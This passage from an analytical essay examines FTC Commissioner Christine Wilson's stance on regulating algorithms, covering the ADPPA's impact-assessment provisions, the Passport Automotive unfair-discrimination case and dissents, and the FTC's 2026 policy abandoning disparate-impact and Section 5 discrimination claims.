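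The bill defined a "covered algorithm" as a process that uses machine learning, other AI techniques or something similarly complex to make decisions, or help people make them, with respect to personal data. Companies above certain size thresholds would have had to assess such an algorithm every year if it posed a "consequential risk of harm", and describe its design, training data, purpose and outputs, and their steps against possible harms. The listed harms included harm to minors, unfair barriers to housing, jobs, health care or credit, and disparate impact by race, sex or political party registration.

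Developers of any size would also have had to evaluate any algorithm designed to help make consequential decisions before deploying it. Companies would have had to send both kinds of report to the FTC within 30 days, but could have kept trade secrets from the public. The feeds that worried Wilson use personal data to choose what a child sees, so they could easily have fallen under these provisions. A separate section would have banned targeted advertising to anyone a company knew to be a minor.

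The bill's requirements overlap heavily with the notice, in which the FTC asked about impact assessments, explanations of automated decisions and ways to reduce bias. The overlap suggests that Wilson objected more to the FTC creating such duties than to the duties themselves. The bill also left the FTC little to decide. The agency could write rules on how large companies should submit their assessments and on which low-risk algorithms to exempt. That is close to the "targeted" rulemaking Wilson had described to senators in 2018.

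The evidence is not conclusive, because the bill was a compromise. Wilson evidently supported it without liking every part, since it would have let individuals sue companies starting two years after it became law, and she had said she was wary of abusive class actions. The bill was also milder than some of the FTC's ideas. It would have required companies to describe what they were doing about disparate impact, but it would not have made every system with a disparate impact illegal or extended protection to homeless people or rural residents. She might well have opposed a law that did these things.

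### What became of the notice and the bill

Neither the FTC's notice nor the ADPPA produced binding rules. The House committee formally reported the ADPPA on December 30, 2022, days before that Congress ended, but it never became law. Some of its opponents had reasons unrelated to the FTC's notice. According to the Congressional Research Service, Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, saw "major enforcement holes" in the bill. Ten attorneys general, including California's, objected that it would stop states from passing stronger laws. The notice may have slightly hurt the bill's chances, but there is little sign that it caused the bill to fail.

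A successor bill, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's 2024 draft *American Privacy Rights Act*, addressed the conflict with a section that would have ended the FTC's commercial surveillance rulemaking. Congress could have done the same in 2022, which makes Wilson's fear look somewhat overstated. The new bill also failed. According to The Record's *As backlash mounts, data privacy bill markup is canceled*, the committee canceled a session on it minutes before it was due to start, after criticism from civil rights and privacy groups and reported opposition from Republican leaders.

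The FTC did not turn its notice into a rule either, and in September 2025 its regulatory agenda still listed the rule as "potential". Under Republican leadership the agency has since moved away from rules on AI, as Coyer (2026) reported in February in *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking*. It is still addressing personal data and automated decisions, and in August 2026 it proposed a policy statement on companies that use personal data to set individual prices, according to Willkie's *FTC seeks public comment on its proposed policy on personalized pricing* (2026). The statement would explain how the FTC intends to enforce Section 5 against such pricing when it is unfair or deceptive, but would not create a new rule.

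## Did she think the FTC could treat discriminatory outcomes as unfair?

In October 2022 Wilson opposed treating unequal outcomes as an unfair practice under Section 5. The FTC had alleged that a group of car dealerships near Washington charged Black and Latino customers more than white customers on average, and the Democratic majority called this unfair as well as a violation of lending law. Wilson supported most of the case but not the unfairness charge. The case did not involve AI, but her position matters for AI because software can also produce unequal outcomes, often without anyone intending it.

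### Harm without intent

Slaughter had been giving examples of this since at least January 2020. In *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, a speech at UCLA, Slaughter (2020) described a program that helped choose chronically ill patients for extra care. The program used patients' past health costs to measure need, which favored White patients because they tended to cost more than equally sick Black patients. Researchers estimated that this cut the number of Black patients selected by more than half. Slaughter saw no reason to think the hospital or the manufacturer wanted this result.

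Nobody in this example had to make a false claim, so the FTC might have no deception to pursue. A law against intentional discrimination would not help either, so an enforcer would have to rely on disparate impact, which does not depend on intent.

Slaughter, Kopec and Batal (2021) gave more examples in *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, a longer article with the same title. In one study, researchers placed three job ads on Facebook with the same specified audience. The ad for a lumber job went to an audience that was 90% male, and the ad for a taxi job went to one that was 75% Black. Another study found that Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than other borrowers for a home-purchase mortgage when they dealt with a lender in person. Online lenders' algorithms also discriminated, but the gap was smaller, at 5.3 basis points. The researchers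 suspected that the algorithms had learned to quote higher prices to people who were unlikely to shop around.

### Slaughter's argument

Slaughter and her co-authors began with civil rights laws, which already ban discrimination in credit, housing, jobs and health care. But some agencies have no explicit power to enforce civil rights, and opaque software makes discrimination even harder to prove. They therefore argued that the FTC should also use its power over unfair practices, "aggressively" if necessary.

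Their argument depends on the three parts of the unfairness test. Paying more or losing an opportunity because of a biased algorithm is an injury, and it can be substantial. People usually cannot avoid it, because they see only their own results and cannot tell that the system is treating a whole group worse. The company could still defend itself by showing that the benefits outweighed the harm, but not just by showing that it meant no harm, because the test does not mention intent. Slaughter and colleagues wrote that disparate impact from neutral proxies should lead to liability even when it is accidental.

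They admitted that unfairness was "an imperfect tool". The injury that unequal outcomes cause can be hard to identify, and the FTC would also have to show that consumers could not reasonably avoid it and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh it.

### A hypothetical lender

Suppose a lender uses an AI model to set interest rates on car loans. Its white and Black borrowers are equally creditworthy, but the model sets average rates of 7% for white borrowers and 8% for Black borrowers. On a five-year loan of $20,000, that difference adds about $570 in interest. The model has no data on race. It has learned that people who do not compare offers will accept higher rates, and more of this lender's Black customers happen to be in that group.

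The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans racial discrimination in every part of a loan, including the interest rate. If the lender had designed the model to charge Black borrowers more, it would clearly have broken this law. Without evidence of intent, the FTC would have to argue disparate impact, first showing that the model put Black borrowers at a disadvantage. The lender could reply that the model met a legitimate business need, but it could still lose if a less discriminatory model would meet the same need.

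The lender could not say that the higher rates reflected a higher risk of default, because the two groups are equally creditworthy. It might say that it could stay in business only by charging what customers would pay. The FTC could answer that a model pricing only risk would also be profitable. The FTC would have a fairly strong case if the law covers disparate impact at all, which the Supreme Court has never decided.

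Under Section 5, the injury would be the extra $570. The lender could argue that borrowers might have avoided it by shopping around, though they had no way of knowing that other people were paying less. The benefits are harder to judge because they depend on how the FTC defines the practice, and that choice could decide the case. If the practice is the use of the model, the lender can count everything the model does for borrowers, such as quick decisions and loans to people whom other lenders reject. If it is only the gap in rates, the lender can count almost no benefits.

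If a company used a similar model to set prices for an exam preparation course, and customers paid in full without borrowing, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would no longer apply. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2022) pointed out, that law covers only credit, while Section 5 covers commerce broadly. The FTC would have to use Section 5 or leave the case alone.

The Princeton Review, a test preparation company, charged more in some areas than in others. According to an analysis that Slaughter and colleagues quoted, Asians were nearly twice as likely as other people to get the higher price.

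### The Passport case

The FTC first used the theory against a company whose salespeople, rather than software, had allegedly treated customers unequally. On October 18, 2022, it announced a settlement with Passport Automotive Group, its president and its vice president. Passport arranged car loans and by default added two percentage points to the lender's interest rate. Employees could reduce this markup for specific reasons, such as a competing offer, but had to document why. According to the FTC, Passport did not enforce this policy, and Black customers paid on average $291 more in interest than similar white customers, while Latino customers paid $235 more.

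The FTC also alleged that Passport advertised cars at one price and then added fees for inspection, reconditioning or certification, which it falsely described as required. One car advertised at $24,050 sold for $26,440. Black customers paid an extra fee 24% more often than white customers, and Latino customers 42% more often. The defendants agreed to pay $3.38 million for refunds. Each dealership also had to either stop charging markups or charge every customer the same markup.

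Two of the four counts in the complaint concerned deceptive prices and fees. Another alleged that the unequal markups violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The remaining count, "Unfair Discrimination", alleged that charging Black and Latino customers more was also an unfair practice under Section 5. Mayer Brown called this count "the real bombshell" in *US FTC Announces Landmark “Unfair” Discrimination Case Against Auto Dealer* (2022).

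The Commission approved the complaint and settlement 4–1, with Phillips voting no. Wilson concurred in part and dissented in part. She opposed the unfair discrimination count, so only Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya supported it.

### Phillips's argument and Wilson's position

Phillips (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips*, argued that Section 5 is not an antidiscrimination law. He wrote that when Congress wants to ban discrimination, it says so and specifies the protected groups and the settings, such as jobs or housing. Section 5 does none of this, so he thought that reading it to cover discrimination would let the FTC condemn almost any unequal outcome, even one based on qualifications or customer loyalty. Some supporters of that reading wanted Section 5 to fill gaps in civil rights law, but Phillips replied that Congress had set the limits of those laws deliberately.

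He also objected to how the majority applied the unfairness test. In an ordinary disparate impact case, a company can win if it had a legitimate need and no less discriminatory way to meet it. The test under Section 5 is whether the harms outweigh the benefits, so the FTC might punish conduct that civil rights law allows. He added that the majority treated the unequal result as if it were the practice itself, which left no real benefits to weigh.

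Two of Phillips's examples involved technology. He thought the FTC could use the theory against a dating service that let users choose partners by race, or a music service whose algorithm recommended more men than women. The music example is weak, because hearing more Ed Sheeran than Taylor Swift is hardly a substantial injury. His point about benefits is more serious for AI. A model that treats one group worse may still help most of its users, and the FTC should consider that benefit when it applies the test.

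*Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article that supports using Section 5 against discriminatory AI, proposes adapting the FTC's approach to data security, with a focus on reducing risk. The FTC might then treat a company's failure to test its model or fix a known problem as the unfair practice, rather than the unequal result itself. That would partly answer Phillips's objection about benefits, but not his argument that Congress never gave the FTC this power.

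Wilson agreed with Phillips that the unfairness count was wrong, but it is unclear how much of his reasoning she shared. According to *Update on Discrimination and Unfairness*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, she agreed with him "on the merits" but wrote mostly about the personal liability of Passport's two executives. She thought there was too little evidence to hold them liable. According to Mayer Brown, Phillips explained their joint position that Section 5 cannot support a discrimination claim. It is fair to attribute that position to Wilson, but not his examples or every step of his argument.

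Neither law firm reports that she objected to the count under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the law firm Hudson Cook, in March 2022 she had also voted for a similar case against another car dealer, Napleton, which the Commission approved 4–0. Khan and Slaughter had wanted to add an unfairness count to that case too, but lacked a majority.

These votes suggest that Wilson was willing to act against unequal outcomes in lending, where Congress had specifically banned discrimination. They fit her 2019 answer to senators, in which she cited the credit laws, not Section 5, as protection against discrimination. She might have supported a case against the hypothetical lender under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but probably not a discrimination case against the exam company under Section 5.

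### The majority's reply

Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya called the unfairness count a "straightforward application of Section 5", according to Mayer Brown. They wrote that Black and Latino customers had suffered a substantial injury by paying more for the same products. These customers could not reasonably avoid the injury because they typically had no way of knowing that white customers paid less. The majority also saw no benefits that outweighed the harm.

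Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya (2024) gave a fuller defense in *Joint Statement*, about a case against Coulter, an Arizona car dealer that had allegedly charged Latino customers nearly $1,200 more than similar white customers. They argued that the same conduct can violate two laws, and that violating a civil rights law should not exempt a company from Section 5. They complained that Melissa Holyoak, a Republican commissioner who opposed the unfairness count, had not said which part of the unfairness test they had failed to meet.

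This is a good answer to Phillips's complaint that the unfairness count in Passport was redundant. The complaint may also have been mistaken. Mayer Brown noted that the FTC had not specifically alleged that Passport's extra fees were part of the credit it offered. If they were not, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would not have covered them, and the unfairness count was the only one that addressed racial differences in the fees.

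The majority had a weaker answer to his concern about limits. Khan and her colleagues said they would judge each case on its facts, but a company still wouldn't know in advance which groups the FTC might protect or which price differences it might challenge.

### The FTC's reversal in 2026

The FTC abandoned the theory on August 7, 2026, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the agency said it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims under any law, or any discrimination claims under Section 5. It would still pursue intentional discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The two remaining commissioners, chairman Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, are Republicans, and both voted for the policy.

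On Section 5, the FTC mostly repeated and extended Phillips's arguments. It cited Chopra's 2020 proposal to use the unfairness power against "discriminatory algorithms and practices" as a sign of how far the theory might reach. It also cited a 2023 decision in which a federal court in Texas rejected a similar theory from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), whose unfairness power is defined in nearly the same words.

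No court has ruled on the FTC's own version of this theory. Passport and Coulter both settled. The day after announcing the Coulter case, the FTC left the unfairness count out of a similar complaint against Asbury, a dealer that had refused to settle. Ferguson concluded at the time that the majority did not want a court to examine its theory.

The FTC also argued that disparate-impact liability pushes companies to balance their results by race. Some companies might do that, but they can also fix a biased algorithm in other ways. In the health care example, a better measure of need could help sick Black patients without a quota. Researchers worked with the manufacturer of that algorithm and reduced the bias by 84%, according to Slaughter.

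Another objection was that enforcers who lack data on race often estimate it from people's surnames and addresses, a method the FTC considered unreliable. Slaughter and colleagues had suggested that lenders collect the data themselves to test their systems, which an exception in the credit rules allows, but very few lenders did.

The new policy went beyond what Phillips had argued in 2022. He had supported the credit count against Passport, and wrote that he knew of no court that had ruled out disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 2026 the FTC decided that the Act covers only intentional discrimination, as the Justice Department and the CFPB had earlier that year. The FTC relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision, which held that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and if that reading fits the law's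 purpose. In 2024 Khan and colleagues had argued that the Act met this standard, and that every court to consider the question had accepted disparate-impact claims. The FTC replied that no appeals court had held that the Act allows them, and that the lower courts had not properly applied the 2015 test.

The FTC cited Wilson once, in a footnote, to note that she had dissented in Passport. It credited the legal arguments to Phillips, Holyoak and Ferguson. The agency now agrees with her that Section 5 does not cover discrimination, but this does not show that she influenced the policy. A more obvious cause is President Trump's executive order of April 2025, which required agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority.

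The FTC also announced agreements to change "certain compliance-related obligations" for Passport, Napleton and a person formerly associated with Coulter. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* described the changes more broadly, reporting that the agency would no longer monitor or enforce the settlements.

Under the new policy, the FTC would not sue the hypothetical lender for discrimination unless it had evidence of intent. The agency would not bring a discrimination case against the exam company even if the company had deliberately charged one racial group more. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, a response from the advocacy group Free Press, called the policy an attack on civil rights enforcement. The policy does not override state laws, and a future Commission could reverse it.
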